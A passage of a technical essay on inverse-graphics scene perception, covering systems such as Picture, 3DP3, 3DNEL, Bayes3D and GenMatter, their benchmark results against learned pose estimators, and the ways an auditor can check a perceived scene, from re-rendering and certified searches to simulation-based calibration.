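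Ordinary renderers don't provide useful derivatives at the edges of objects. In the five-pixel example, sliding the box by a tenth of a pixel usually changes nothing, but occasionally one pixel jumps from 3 m to 2 m, so the derivative is zero almost everywhere. Differentiable renderers commonly soften the edges, so that a pixel half covered by the box gets a depth of 2.5 m, which changes smoothly as the box moves. Since nothing in the scene is 2.5 m away, the softened score is computed on a slightly different image, and someone checking the result should score the final scene again with sharp edges.

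With suitable step sizes and a smooth score, gradient descent approaches a scene that no small change improves, though a very different scene may be better. For example, if the search starts with a mug's handle on the wrong side, it can get stuck there. Gradient descent also can't add an object or turn a cube into a cylinder, because these changes are not continuous. And it returns a single scene with no indication of the alternatives. One remedy is Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which uses gradients to propose large changes that are likely to be accepted, then applies the usual acceptance rule, which preserves the guarantee of MCMC.

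### Networks propose and the model scores

All these methods are faster with good guesses, and a neural network can often make one in a fraction of a second. In Yuille and Kersten's scheme, a network therefore proposes scenes and the generative model is used to test them. The q terms in the acceptance rule correct for bias in the network's proposals, so in the long run the search still samples from the right distribution.

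Suppose scene A is twice as probable as scene B under the posterior, but a badly biased network proposes B nine times out of ten. From A, the chain accepts a proposal of B with probability ½ × (0.1/0.9), or about 5.6%. From B, it always accepts a proposal of A. So at each step it moves from A to B with probability 0.9 × 0.056, or about 5%, and from B to A with probability 10%. These rates balance when the chain spends two-thirds of its time at A, which matches the posterior, so the network's bias affects only the speed of the search.

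That argument holds only if the network sometimes proposes A. If it proposes A once in a million attempts, a run of a thousand steps will almost certainly miss it. If it never proposes A, no amount of computing will help unless the system has other kinds of move. The generative model can reject bad proposals, but it only scores the scenes it is given, so it can't correct for A's absence.

*Picture*, by Kulkarni, Kohli and colleagues, turned this division of labour into a general tool in 2015. It is a programming language in which a researcher writes a scene model and then selects from a library of search methods. The graphics programs of 2013 changed one variable at a time, which restricted them to simple scenes. Picture's example program for faces is much larger. It uses 99 coefficients for the shape and 99 for the texture of each of four parts (the nose, eyes, lips and outline), which makes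 792 numbers, plus those for the camera and the light.

Changing them one by one would be painfully slow, so Picture includes moves that change many at once. In an elliptical slice move, the program combines the current list of numbers S with a fresh random list θ drawn from the prior:

S′ = √(1 − α²) S + αθ

A small α changes every number a little, and α = 1 replaces them all. For a Gaussian prior centred on zero, the square root keeps the new numbers in the range typical of the prior, so large moves do not automatically produce grotesque faces.

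The program also learns where to start. Before it is given a photograph, it draws many random faces from its own prior (100,000 in the published example), renders them, and stores each scene with a neural network's summary of the rendered picture. Given a new photograph, it looks up the closest summaries and proposes variations on their scenes. The example program runs 20 rounds of these proposals, then 200 rounds of elliptical slice moves. Nobody has to label any images, since the model creates its own training data. But the stored pictures only contain what the model can draw, so the proposals are poor for photographs that depart from the model's assumptions, which are also the ones where the search is hardest.

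Kulkarni and colleagues used Picture to recover 3D faces, human poses and the shapes of objects that are symmetric around an axis, and described it as competitive with specially engineered baselines on all three tasks. The face images were projections of laser scans from the same source as the face model's average shape and variations. They are a good test of the search, but a weaker test of how well the method would work on ordinary snapshots, whose faces and lighting the model might not fit as well.

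### 3DP3 and the floating bowl

3DP3, from 2021, works on real depth images of cluttered tables. It first learns each object's shape from five depth images taken from different sides. To do this, it divides space into small cubes called voxels and traces the camera's rays through them. It marks a voxel as empty if a ray passed through it and as occupied if a ray stopped there. A voxel that no ray reached keeps its 50% prior probability of being occupied. The learned shapes overlapped the true ones by 92% to 98%, measured as shared volume divided by combined volume.

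A scene in 3DP3 is a tree. Each object either has a free position and orientation in the room or rests on a face of another object. For a resting object, the prior on its position along the surface is uniform over a metre in each direction. The prior also favours nearly parallel faces and gives the gap between them a normal distribution with mean zero and a standard deviation of 1 cm. The search alternates between Metropolis-Hastings moves on the objects' poses and moves that reattach an object to a different support without changing where any object is.

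Gothoskar and colleagues tested 3DP3 on 2,949 images of 21 household objects from YCB-Video, a standard robotics dataset. The baseline was DenseFusion, a neural network that estimates each object's pose (its position and orientation) from colour and depth. 3DP3 started from DenseFusion's estimates, so the experiment measures how much a generative model can improve a network's output. The error is the average distance from points on the object at its estimated pose to the nearest points on the object at its true pose.

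MIT's own news article, *Machines that see the world more like humans do*, illustrates the improvement with a bowl. A network may place the bowl slightly above the table, and 3DP3 can correct this by setting it down. Lead author Nishad Gothoskar says in the article that without contacts, a floating object "would be a valid explanation". The team also ran 3DP3 with contacts switched off, which shows how much they contributed. The averages in the last two rows weight all 21 objects equally.

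| Share of estimates within the limit | DenseFusion | 3DP3 without contacts | Full 3DP3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bowl, 0.5 cm | 50% | 87% | 93% |
| Bowl, 1 cm | 56% | 96% | 96% |
| Bowl, 2 cm | 94% | 96% | 96% |
| Average of 21 objects, 0.5 cm | 69% | 80% | 82% |
| Average of 21 objects, 2 cm | 97% | 97% | 97% |

Contacts contributed little to the correction. For the bowl at the strictest limit, fitting the depth image accounted for 37 of the 43 points gained, and contacts accounted for the other six. At 1 cm, contacts added nothing.

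Under the contact prior, a bowl 2 cm above the table scores 2 nats lower than one resting on it, a factor of about 7. In the five-pixel example, with its 10% outlier rate, changing a single reading from an exact match to an outlier lowers the score by 5.2 nats, and a nearby bowl covers hundreds of pixels or more. If the depth readings clearly favour either a floating or a resting bowl, they therefore determine the result regardless of the prior. The contact term decides only between poses that fit the readings about equally well. 3DP3 produces many such ties, because its likelihood is flat within a small distance of each rendered point. This would explain why contacts help with the last few millimetres and not with larger errors.

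3DP3 makes some of its proposals with iterative closest point, an old technique that slides a shape onto a cloud of measured points. The published comparison doesn't include DenseFusion followed by this technique alone, so some of the 37 points could come from the alignment, which needs no probabilistic score, rather than from either term. The percentages also summarize 406 images of the bowl, so they don't show whether it was floating, tilted or shifted sideways in any one of them.

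The prior is also a rather weak form of common sense. Its bell curve is symmetric, so a bowl sunk 1 cm into the table is as probable as one floating 1 cm above it. Gothoskar and colleagues acknowledge that the model allows objects to overlap and does not account for whether they would fall over. If a robot held a bowl just above the table, the contact term would tend to place the bowl on the table in the inferred scene. The team also warns that a badly chosen contact prior could make such technology less reliable when the scene includes a person in a wheelchair.

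3DP3 and DenseFusion tie at the 2 cm limit, so on this benchmark the generative model mostly turned roughly right poses into precise ones. That precision is useful for a robot hand, but it doesn't show that the model catches gross mistakes. DenseFusion remained ahead at 0.5 cm on three of the 21 objects, including the mug.

A second test ran 3DP3 without DenseFusion's help on 2,000 synthetic images of harder scenes. 3DP3 did far better than DenseFusion on single objects, stacks and objects partly outside the picture. For a sugar box alone on a table, it was within 0.5 cm in 90% of images, compared with 17% for DenseFusion. Synthetic depth images suit a system that predicts depth with a renderer, so the gap may be different with a real camera. Results for partly hidden objects were mixed. 3DP3 did much better on a coffee can but worse on a cracker box, with 37% to DenseFusion's 59%. MIT News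 nevertheless reported that it performed "far better" when objects partially obstructed one another.

3DP3 ran about 20 times slower than DenseFusion. The team ran DenseFusion, a neural network, on a machine with a more powerful graphics processor, so the ratio is only a rough guide. In the MIT News article, senior author Vikash Mansinghka said there was still "a long way to go" before the approach would be fast and robust enough for demanding real-time use.

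### Scoring thousands of scenes at once

Graphics processors were an obvious way to gain speed, since they are built mainly for rendering and can run the same calculation on many scenes at once. Two systems from 2023 relied on them.

3DNEL, a system by Zhou and colleagues, takes candidate poses for one object at a time and scores hundreds of scenes in parallel. It replaces the current pose with the best candidate if this raises the score. The candidates come from a coarse search guided by neural features, from alignment with the depth points, and from small random changes. The coarse search took 0.2 seconds, compared with 1.2 seconds for the method used by SurfEMB, the neural system that supplies 3DNEL's features. The rest of the search took about a second per object on an NVIDIA A100, a data-centre processor.

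When 3DNEL analyses a still image, it keeps only improvements, so it is hill climbing rather than sampling from the posterior. The long-run guarantee of MCMC therefore does not apply to its answer, and the search can get stuck when two objects have to move together. The particle filter used for video does keep a range of possible scenes.

Zhou and colleagues' experiments also separate the contributions of proposing and scoring. On YCB-Video, SurfEMB had an average recall of 80.00%. When they started from SurfEMB's poses and improved them with their own score and search, recall rose to 82.73%. Better initial candidates raised it to the full system's 84.85%. Removing any one of the three kinds of proposal lowered that figure by between 3 and 7 points. Removing a neural detector that indicates roughly where each object is in the image lowered it by almost 13 points, to 72.08%, so the system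 depends heavily on a discriminative network even though its score is generative.

3DNEL also uses SurfEMB's features both to guide its choice of candidate poses and to help score them, so a systematic error in the features could produce a wrong pose and then raise its score. The depth term is a more independent check. An auditor could score the final scene with depth alone and look for cases where the depth and feature terms disagree.

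Bayes3D searches by rendering and scoring 2,048 scenes in parallel, without a neural network. Gothoskar and colleagues measured its speed by having it track a camera moving around a single object in synthetic video. They gave the program the camera's correct pose in the first frame.

| Image size | Frames per second | Position error | Orientation error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 × 25 | 103–104 | 0.13–0.65 cm | 1.5–3.7° |
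| 50 × 50 | 79–84 | 0.002–0.39 cm | 0.8–2.0° |
| 100 × 100 | 35–38 | 0.002–0.32 cm | 0.7–1.3° |
| 200 × 200 | 14 | 0.002–0.27 cm | 0.7–1.3° |

The team calls this faster than real time, which is true for video at 30 frames per second up to 100 × 100 pixels, far below the resolution of ordinary cameras. Going from 100 to 200 pixels a side barely improved accuracy, so low resolution did little harm with one object in view. It would matter more for small or distant objects.

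Two other tests measured uncertainty. In one, the system had to estimate which way a mug was facing when its handle might be out of sight. In the other, it had to judge whether a partly hidden object was a hammer or a dumbbell. Bayes3D matched convolutional neural networks (a standard kind of image-processing network) trained on far more data, and held up better when the test scenes differed slightly from the training scenes. Its object models took up 16 kilobytes, compared with 12.6 and 27.9 megabytes for the networks. The results support the claim that explicit models need little data. But the team trained these networks specially for the comparison, so the results don't show how Bayes3D compares with leading pose estimators. Tests on a real robot arm were demonstrations without accuracy figures.

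### Work from 2025 and 2026

Gothoskar's 2025 MIT doctoral thesis, *Scaling 3D Scene Perception via Probabilistic Programming*, follows this line of work from 3DP3, which matched known objects to still images, through Bayes3D to a new system called Gen3D. Gen3D represents matter at several levels of detail and tracks it in real time. The abstract describes Gen3D's tracking as competitive with vision transformers, a widely used kind of neural network, and with 3D Gaussian splatting, which represents a scene as a cloud of soft blobs. The thesis also covers DurableVS, which models a robot together with several cameras to control the robot precisely.

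GenMatter, published in 2026 by some of the same researchers, goes further in this direction and needs no library of object shapes. It groups the points in a video into small Gaussian particles, here meaning bits of matter rather than whole scenes, and then groups the particles into clusters that move together. Li and colleagues use blocked Gibbs sampling, a form of MCMC that redraws one group of variables at a time from its exact distribution given all the others. Every draw is accepted, and a graphics processor can update thousands of points simultaneously. A cluster's movement has no simple formula to draw from, so the program enumerates a grid of small shifts and rotations.

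Li and colleagues compared GenMatter with CoTracker3, a neural network trained to follow points through video. For this comparison, they devised a measure of how much of the tracked matter stayed on the right object. GenMatter scored 0.79 and CoTracker3 0.78, with wide, overlapping confidence intervals. The measure weights GenMatter's particles by size but CoTracker3's points equally, so the scores support a rough tie at most. On 140 videos of camouflaged objects that could be detected only by their motion, GenMatter's overlap with the true object was 0.72, compared with 0.67 and 0.26 for two neural systems.

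GenMatter ran at 0.8 frames per second when it processed every point. With one point in 128, it ran at 9.8 frames per second with no statistically significant loss of accuracy, but at one in 512 its score fell sharply to 0.56. A designer can therefore trade accuracy for speed without retraining, though 9.8 frames per second is still slower than ordinary video. The program also carries only one sample of the posterior from frame to frame, which was enough for good tracking but can't show how uncertain the system is. Performance gets worse when an object disappears completely behind another, the situation in which 3DNEL needed 400 alternatives.

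Other groups have combined search with more learning. The 2026 robot-grasping system that uses both colour and depth relies on differentiable rendering, and Infer3D searches among the scenes its neural networks can generate.

### How they compare with learned pose estimators

Zhou and colleagues (2023) still provide the most direct comparison of these systems, using YCB-Video and allowing training only on synthetic images.

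| System | Average recall |
|---|---|
| GDRNPP | 90.6% |
| 3DNEL | 84.85% |
| SurfEMB | 80.00% |
| Coupled Iterative Refinement | 76.58% |
| FFB6D | 75.80% |
| CosyPose | 71.42% |
| MegaPose | 63.3% |

All the systems except 3DNEL are discriminative. MegaPose had a harder task because it can also handle objects that were not in its training data. Zhou and colleagues say 3DNEL is on a par with the state of the art and point out that GDRNPP, which appeared at about the same time, needed extensive tuning. That is a fair point about effort, but GDRNPP's lead of nearly six points is too large to call parity. 3DNEL's advantage over SurfEMB was also smaller on two other collections, at 2.7 and 0.7 points.

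Large errors may matter more for safety than average accuracy. Across 4,123 objects, 3DNEL made fewer than half as many large errors as SurfEMB. Many of SurfEMB's failures involved similar-looking objects, such as a pair of clamps that it put in the same place. SurfEMB estimates each object separately, while 3DNEL has to account for the whole image, and putting both clamps in the same place would leave one of them unexplained. This is perhaps the best evidence that scoring complete scenes catches errors that a network makes. But the team did not report the same count for GDRNPP, the best learned estimator, which may have made even fewer large errors than 3DNEL.

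Neither Bayes3D nor GenMatter reports a score on this benchmark, and the claims for Gen3D are about tracking. None of them shows that inverse graphics has overtaken learned estimators at finding the pose of a known object in a single image. Learned estimators have also had three more years to improve, so the 2023 gap is a poor guide to the gap today.

The generative systems have a clearer advantage in accepting new knowledge without new training. Zhou and colleagues added to 3DNEL the assumption that the objects in a video were standing still and only the camera was moving. This required changing how the search proposes poses, but not the networks. Average recall over the 12 test videos rose from about 84% when each frame was processed separately to about 95%. The tracker was also given the correct poses in the first frame, so not all of this gain came from the new assumption.

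The main drawback is still speed. At one second per object, a table with five objects takes about five seconds, which is fast enough for a robot clearing dishes. But a car at 50 km/h travels about 14 metres in the time it takes to process one object. Recomputing the score of a reported scene is much faster than the search because it takes only one rendering. Showing that the search did not miss a better scene can take as long as the search itself, or far longer.

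## Which parts of the result an auditor can check

Suppose a robot reports that a mug stands 40 cm from the edge of a table. Checking this report can mean five things. An auditor might read the assumptions behind it, recompute how well the reported scene fits the sensor data, score an alternative scene with the mug at 45 cm, show that the search missed no better scene, or show that the mug really is 40 cm from the edge.

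| What the auditor checks | Who can do it | What they need | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The assumptions | Anyone who can read the code | The prior, renderer and noise model | Hours or days of reading |
| The fit of the reported scene | Anyone who can run the renderer | The recorded data and the scene | One rendering |
| A rival scene | Anyone who can run the renderer | The same, plus an idea for a rival | One rendering per rival |
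| The completeness of the search | A specialist | A proof, or many test runs | From under a minute to hours, and often out of reach |
| The truth of the scene | Someone with other access to it | A tape measure, a second sensor or labelled data | Varies, but impossible from the image alone |

An auditor can easily check the model's assumptions, how well the result fits the image, and how it compares with particular rival explanations. These checks don't show that the search was thorough or that the result is true. They are still more than a plain classifier offers, because an auditor can read its weights but learns little from them, and its scores for rival labels all come from the network being audited.

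### Three premises

The argument for auditing inverse graphics has three premises: the system returns a full scene hypothesis, that hypothesis's score does not depend on how the system found it, and a wrong scene leaves a visible residual. If all three held, an auditor could catch any wrong answer by rendering the scene once, without trusting the search.

A scene hypothesis is full if the renderer can draw it without further information. For a depth image this means the shapes, their poses and the camera, which the tabletop systems generally provide. 3DP3, however, treats each object's shape as uncertain, so a scene's score is an average over possible shapes. Gothoskar and colleagues estimated this average from five sampled shapes and reused the same five for every score, so an auditor who drew five new ones would get a somewhat different number. The effect was small in their tests, where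 the outer surfaces of the objects were nearly certain. Even when a scene is full, an auditor can reproduce its score only if the log contains the raw sensor data, the camera's pose and lens parameters, the object models, the noise parameters and any random samples used in the score.

An auditor can usually check a scene's score without trusting the method that found the scene, much as anyone can check a factorisation by multiplying the factors. 3DNEL is a partial exception because features from the same network help both to find its scenes and to score them.

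Probabilities are harder to check than scores because each one depends on the scores of all possible scenes. In the five-pixel example, hypothesis A's probability of 99.99% depends on hypothesis B and on the box's two other possible positions, which score about 20,000 and 400 million times worse than A. An auditor has to score all four positions to confirm that figure. With two objects on a table, an auditor can easily recompute the ratio between any two scenes' scores, but not the probability of either scene, because that requires scoring all 19 trillion arrangements.

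The premise about residuals is the weak one. Some wrong scenes leave no residual at all, as with the toy bear and the real bear, and others leave one too small to notice in the total score. Suppose a depth image has 10,000 readings, the noise model expects 10% outliers, and the reported scene omits a cable that covers ten pixels in a horizontal row. The number of outliers varies from image to image with a standard deviation of 30, so the cable's ten would not stand out. They are easier to notice on a map of the residuals. If pixels failed independently, ten outliers in a horizontal row would occur by chance in only about one image in a million. Real sensors also fail in patches, so such a row justifies a closer look but doesn't prove that the scene is wrong.

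A correct scene can also leave large residuals, as with the glass box, so an auditor can't tell from a large residual whether the scene, the renderer or the noise model is wrong.

### One better rival is enough

Reporting a scene as the best one means that no other scene scores higher. A single higher-scoring scene disproves this, and anyone can confirm it by rendering both scenes and comparing their scores. The higher-scoring scene can come from a neural network, a competitor's software or a lucky guess.

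If the system reports a probability, an auditor can expose overconfidence with a rival scene that scores clearly worse than the reported one. For example, the reported scene cannot have a posterior probability of 99% if another scene on the same grid scores more than 1/99 as high.

Failing to find a better arrangement proves much less. Suppose an auditor scores a million random arrangements of two objects and none beats the reported scene. The auditor can then be 95% confident that fewer than about three in a million of all arrangements are better, but with 19 trillion possible arrangements, that still allows for about 56 million better ones. A failed search among plausible alternatives is stronger evidence than failed random guessing, although it is hard to say how much stronger.

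When a test includes the true scene, an auditor can compare its score with that of the scene the system reported. For the extra-large clamp in YCB-Video, 3DP3's estimates were off by more than 2 cm in 31% of 682 images, compared with 26% for DenseFusion, the network whose estimates it started from. Scoring the labelled pose in each of these images would show whether an error came from the search or the model. If the labelled pose scores higher than the reported one, the search missed a better-scoring pose. If it scores lower, the model gives a wrong pose the higher score, so more searching will not help.

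### Searches that come with a guarantee

*PERCH* (Narayanan and Likhachev, 2015) proves a guarantee for a search over rendered depth scenes. It measures a scene's error by counting the recorded points with no rendered point within a set distance, plus the rendered points with no recorded point within that distance. Both leaving out an object and inventing one therefore increase the error.

PERCH avoids rendering most of the possible arrangements by adding objects one at a time, in an order in which no new object hides an earlier one. Each new object then adds rendered points without removing any, so the total cost is a sum with one term per object, and the search can postpone any partial scene whose cost is already high. Narayanan and Likhachev show that the search will find a complete scene if its tree contains one, and that this scene's cost is at most w times the lowest cost of any complete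 scene in the tree, where w is a number the user chooses.

The guarantee was fairly loose in practice. The main tests used w = 3, so if the best scene left 200 points unexplained, PERCH could return one that left 600. The grid had steps of 4 cm and 22.5 degrees, and a local alignment step refined each pose. Even so, the average run took 6.5 minutes on two 40-core cloud machines and generated about 15,600 scenes. Each run had a 15-minute limit, after which PERCH returned the best scene found so far, but the guarantee does not cover an unfinished search. *PERCH 2.0* (2020) speeds up the method with graphics processors.

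PERCH also assumes that the auditor knows the number and types of objects present, that the objects vary only in position on the table and rotation about a vertical axis, and that someone has removed the background from the data. It excludes pairs of objects that each hide part of the other, which can happen with a horseshoe. Narayanan and Likhachev caution that a cost close to the optimum does not bound the error in the objects' poses. PERCH placed 69 of 80 objects within 10 cm of their true positions.

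Yang and Carlone (2021), in *Certifiably Optimal Outlier-Robust Geometric Perception*, provide certificates for individual answers. Their methods start from measurements such as matched points, for example the corners of a satellite in a 3D model and the pixels where a detector located those corners. Some matches are wrong. The aim is to find the pose with the lowest total cost, where each match contributes:

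min(r²/β², 1)

Here r is the mismatch between the pose and that match, and β is the largest mismatch that still counts as correct. A wrong match adds at most 1 to the objective, however bad it is. If correct matches have Gaussian errors and wrong ones are uniformly distributed, minimising the objective is equivalent to finding the most probable pose under a uniform prior. The certificate therefore depends on the assumptions of a noise model much like the one in the five-pixel example.

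This cost has many local minima, so an ordinary search cannot tell whether it has found the lowest one. Yang and Carlone rewrite the problem in terms of a large matrix and drop the one constraint that makes it hard. What remains is a convex problem, in which every local minimum is also a global one. Dropping a constraint can only lower the minimum, so the relaxed minimum f* is a lower bound on the true minimum p*. Any pose that a search finds has a cost p̂ at or above p*:

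f* ≤ p* ≤ p̂

If f* and p̂ are equal, no pose has a lower objective value. If they differ, the pose is not the best or the relaxation is too loose, but the gap still limits how much better another pose could be. Yang and Carlone accept a relative gap below 0.1% as a certificate. They also want the method to report failure on hard cases instead of presenting an unproven answer as certain. The pose can come from any fast heuristic, so an auditor need not trust the program that proposed it.

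In Yang and Carlone's simulations, the relaxation was usually exact even when 60% to 90% of the measurements were wrong, depending on the problem. When they aligned two point clouds using 100 matches, 90 of them wrong, the method certified its answer in 17 of 20 runs. It also found and certified a satellite's pose from 11 matched points in under a minute. They describe the method as still far from real time.

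The certificate shows that an answer minimizes the cost function, but that answer can still be far from the truth. When 27 of 30 measurements of a rotation were wrong, the certified answer could be about 100 degrees off, presumably because chance agreement among the wrong measurements outweighed the three correct ones. Yang and Carlone refer to earlier work on "estimation contracts", which specify how many correct measurements guarantee that the best answer is close to the true one. But an engineer still needs outside evidence that a particular image satisfies the contract.

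Extending these certificates to rendered images would be difficult. The method requires squared errors that are polynomials in the unknowns, but a rendered depth jumps wherever one object starts to hide another. The main matrix would also be very large. For N measurements of a rotation, which the method describes with nine numbers, it has 10(N + 1) rows, or about 1,000 for 100 measurements and about 100,000 for a depth image of 100 by 100 pixels.

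### Testing the search on simulated scenes

Most inverse-graphics searches have no such proof, but their generative models can produce unlimited test cases with known answers. *Validating Bayesian Inference Algorithms with Simulation-Based Calibration* (Talts, Betancourt and colleagues, 2018) turned this into a general procedure. The tester draws a scene from the prior, renders it and adds noise from the noise model. The inference program receives only the resulting image and returns, say, nine independent samples from its posterior. The tester then ranks the mug's true position among the nine sampled ones.

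If the program samples correctly, the true position behaves like one more sample, so it is equally likely to take any of the ten ranks. Over many simulated scenes, the ranks form a flat histogram. If the program is overconfident, its samples lie too close together and the true position ranks first or last too often.

A flat histogram is evidence that the prior, renderer, noise model and search are consistent with one another, but not that they match the world, because every test image comes from the model. Modrák, Moon and colleagues (2022) state this limit explicitly in *Simulation-Based Calibration Checking for Bayesian Computation* and recommend combining the procedure with checks on real data, such as analysing residuals.

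A program that ignores its camera and returns random scenes from the prior would still pass the rank test, because the true scene is also a random draw from the prior and the ranks are therefore flat. Modrák and colleagues therefore recommend also ranking the scenes by their likelihood. The true scene usually fits its image far better than random scenes do, so it would nearly always rank first, and the program would fail.

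The test measures average behaviour over the whole prior. As *Bayesian Workflow* (2020) points out, inference that is calibrated on average need not be calibrated for any particular value. A search that always confuses two clamps might pass if clamps are rare in the prior. *Posterior SBC* (Säilynoja, Schmitt and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by testing near the observed data. The method draws scenes from the program's posterior for the real image, simulates a new image from each scene, and runs the program on the old and new images together. If the program works, the ranks of the drawn scenes should again have a flat distribution. In one example, a statistical model of 50 groups of measurements, the ordinary test missed a fault even with many runs, and the new version found it.

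Both versions require running the program many times. At five seconds per image, 1,000 tests take about 83 minutes, which is reasonable for a laboratory but too slow for a robot about to pick up a mug. *Approximate posterior recalibration* (2026) builds on the same test to correct a program's uncertainty intervals, instead of only detecting that they are wrong.

Bidirectional Monte Carlo measures error more directly. *Sandwiching the marginal likelihood using bidirectional Monte Carlo* (Grosse, Ghahramani and Adams, 2015) uses it to estimate p(image), the denominator in Bayes' rule, which is the sum of prior times likelihood over all scenes. An auditor who knew p(image) could turn any scene's score into a probability.

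The method starts with a random scene from the prior and moves it step by step towards scenes that fit the image. This yields an estimate of p(image) that is right on average but usually too low, because most runs miss some of the scenes that fit. The chance that the estimate's logarithm is too high by b nats or more is at most e^(−b), which is under 1% for 5 nats. Running the process backwards to the prior, starting from a scene drawn exactly from the posterior, yields an estimate that is usually too high. The true value very probably lies between the two estimates.

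The backward run needs an exact sample from the posterior, which is normally what nobody can get. For a simulated image, however, the scene that generated the image is such a sample. Grosse, Ancha and Roy (2016), in *Measuring the reliability of MCMC inference with bidirectional Monte Carlo*, showed that the average gap between the two logarithms also limits how far the program's samples can be from the true posterior. They measure this distance with the Jeffreys divergence:

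Σ (p − q) ln(p/q)

Here p is the true posterior probability of each scene and q is the probability that the program returns it. If the true posterior is two-thirds for scene A and one-third for scene B, and the program returns A 99% of the time, the divergence is about 1.3 nats. If the program never returns B, the divergence is infinite.

The bound is rigorous only for simulated images. For real images, Grosse, Ancha and Roy suggest estimating general settings such as the noise level from the real data, simulating new data with those settings, and checking that the program behaves similarly on both. The method applies directly to algorithms that approach the posterior in stages, such as sequential Monte Carlo, but not to ordinary MCMC.

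*AIDE* (Cusumano-Towner and Mansinghka, 2017) estimates the same divergence on real data by comparing a fast program with a slow one that the tester trusts, such as a run with hundreds of thousands of particles. The estimate is, if anything, too high on average. In one experiment, a program missed one of the two peaks in a posterior. A common diagnostic suggested that the program had nearly converged, but AIDE detected the missing peak.

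If the slow, trusted program misses the same peak, AIDE cannot detect the problem. Cusumano-Towner and Mansinghka say that making sure this program is accurate enough is intrinsically hard, and they doubt that near-exact inference is feasible for most interesting models. AIDE was also not yet practical for MCMC, so it would suit Bayes3D, which uses sequential Monte Carlo, better than 3DP3.

### What a classifier can guarantee

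Classifiers have guarantees of their own. A local robustness proof establishes that no small change to an image can change its label. For a network f, an image x and a radius ε, the theorem is:

f(x′) = f(x) for every image x′ with |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε at every pixel i

The guarantee that the label stays the same within the radius is a fact about the network and needs no assumptions about how the world produces images. It covers every image within the radius, which no finite set of tests could do. But the original label may be wrong, since a network can label a real bear as a toy and keep that label throughout the radius. The radius is also typically only a few brightness levels out of 255, while moving the camera by a few centimetres can change many pixels by far more. *Runtime Safety Monitoring of Deep Neural Networks for Perception* (Schotschneider, Pavlitska and Zöllner, 2025) describes a monitor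 that uses a small radius as a warning sign, because images altered to fool a network tended to have smaller radii than correctly classified ones.

Conformal prediction replaces a single label with a set of labels. An engineer runs the classifier on, say, 99 labelled photographs that it did not train on. For each one, the engineer records 1 minus the score the classifier gave the correct label, and takes the 90th smallest of these numbers as a threshold. For a new photograph, the set contains every label for which 1 minus the score is no greater than the threshold. The set has at least a 90% chance of containing the correct label if the new photograph and the 99 are exchangeable, which roughly means that they come from the same source in no particular order. This guarantee holds however bad the classifier is, but a bad classifier produces large, uninformative sets.

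This guarantee concerns the correct label, unlike any comparison of a rendering with an image. But it requires labelled data from the right source, and it holds only on average. Suppose 95% of the photographs come from bedrooms and 5% from forests. The sets could contain the correct label for 94% of the bedroom photographs and only 14% of the forest ones, and coverage would still be 90% overall.

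A calibration test checks, for instance, whether labels with a score of 0.97 are correct 97% of the time. With 1,000 such labels, the standard error is about half a percentage point. The result applies only to images similar to those tested, and Schotschneider and colleagues note that networks tend to be overconfident on unfamiliar inputs.

Engineers should apply conformal prediction and calibration tests to the distances that an inverse-graphics system reports, just as they can to a classifier's outputs, because these methods compare the distances with the real world. Simulation-based calibration cannot do that. Rendering adds evidence about the particular image the system is interpreting, which an average over other images does not provide.

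### A renderer can check a network's answer

To check an answer, an auditor needs a forward model, which is a program that predicts sensor data from a scene, and the answer must be complete enough to render. A label alone is not enough, but the answer can come from either a search or a network. For example, DenseFusion has no renderer of its own, but anyone who has the object's shape and the camera's parameters can render the pose it estimates and score the result against the sensor data, as 3DP3 does.

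A robot's designers could use the best network available and keep a renderer only to check its answers, which weakens the case for inverse graphics as a complete method of perception. They could then reject a bad pose but not repair it, and they might lose the record of alternatives that a search can provide. Given the speed of networks, that would be acceptable for many applications. Tests of the search can also be applied to networks. Säilynoja and colleagues use posterior simulation-based calibration (SBC) on a neural network that produces posterior samples directly.

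### Stating what correct perception means

A forward model is also useful before any real image arrives. To prove that a vehicle perceives obstacles correctly, engineers first have to define "correctly", and nobody has a formal definition of which arrays of pixels show a pedestrian. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) makes the related point that, for AI systems in general, engineers without a world model can verify only how a system's outputs relate to its inputs, not their effects on the world.

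With a scene model, a renderer and a noise model, the requirement becomes a formula. For the distance to the nearest obstacle it might be:

P(|d̂(image) − d(S)| ≤ 0.5 m | S) ≥ 0.999 for every scene S that the model covers

Here d(S) is the distance in scene S, d̂ is the perception system's estimate, and the probability comes from the noise the model adds to the rendering. The perception system can use any method, such as a neural network or a search. Engineers can try to prove the formula, and testers can look for a scene where it fails.

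A proof would not show whether the scenes the model covers include real streets, or whether the real camera behaves like the renderer and noise model. The remaining doubt is about the model rather than the perception system. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that any strategy for safe AI rests on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. This is a good reason to prefer a written model, since people can dispute or test explicit assumptions, but those assumptions could still be false.

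How explicit the assumptions are depends on the kind of model. Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by how much safety they would provide. They place black-box learned simulators near the bottom and probabilistic models fully audited by human experts well above them. They describe probabilistic programs as a promising way to model the world and cite 3DP3 as an example. On their scale, Bayes3D's written-out prior could plausibly reach the audited level for a tabletop scene, while Infer3D's neural scene prior is closer to a black box.

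They also suggest a simple way to include doubt about the model in the guarantee. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a property proved for n steps holds in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. A car that processes ten images a second takes 36,000 steps in an hour. Over that hour, the bound is 96.5% if ε is one in a million and 2.7% if ε is one in ten thousand. An engineer would need measurements from real streets to estimate ε, because the model is right about simulated scenes by construction.

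## When a wrong scene fits the image well

Re-rendering a scene exposes an error only if the error changes the predicted data. An error can therefore go undetected when two different scenes render alike. It can also go undetected when the true object is missing from the model and the system fits something else to its pixels, or when the model is so flexible that it can fit almost any image even when it assumes the wrong shape.

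### A panel with the same front as the box

In the example with five depth readings, hypothesis A puts a box on pixels 2 and 3. Hypothesis C replaces the box with a thin panel that has the same outline and stands where the front of the box would be, 2 m from the sensor. The sensor receives nothing from the back of either object, so C renders to the same five distances as A and leaves the same residuals. The readings cannot distinguish the two scenes under any noise model, and more readings from the same position would not help.

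The prior therefore determines which scene is more probable. In a warehouse where boxes outnumber panels by 50 to 1, the probability of a box is 98%. In a shop where cardboard displays outnumber boxes by 4 to 1, it is 20%. If the two are equally common, the posterior probability of A drops from the 99.99% calculated earlier to about 50%, even though the sensor, the readings and the noise model are the same. The earlier figure was correct only for a list of scenes that included no panels.

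### Shape, paint and light

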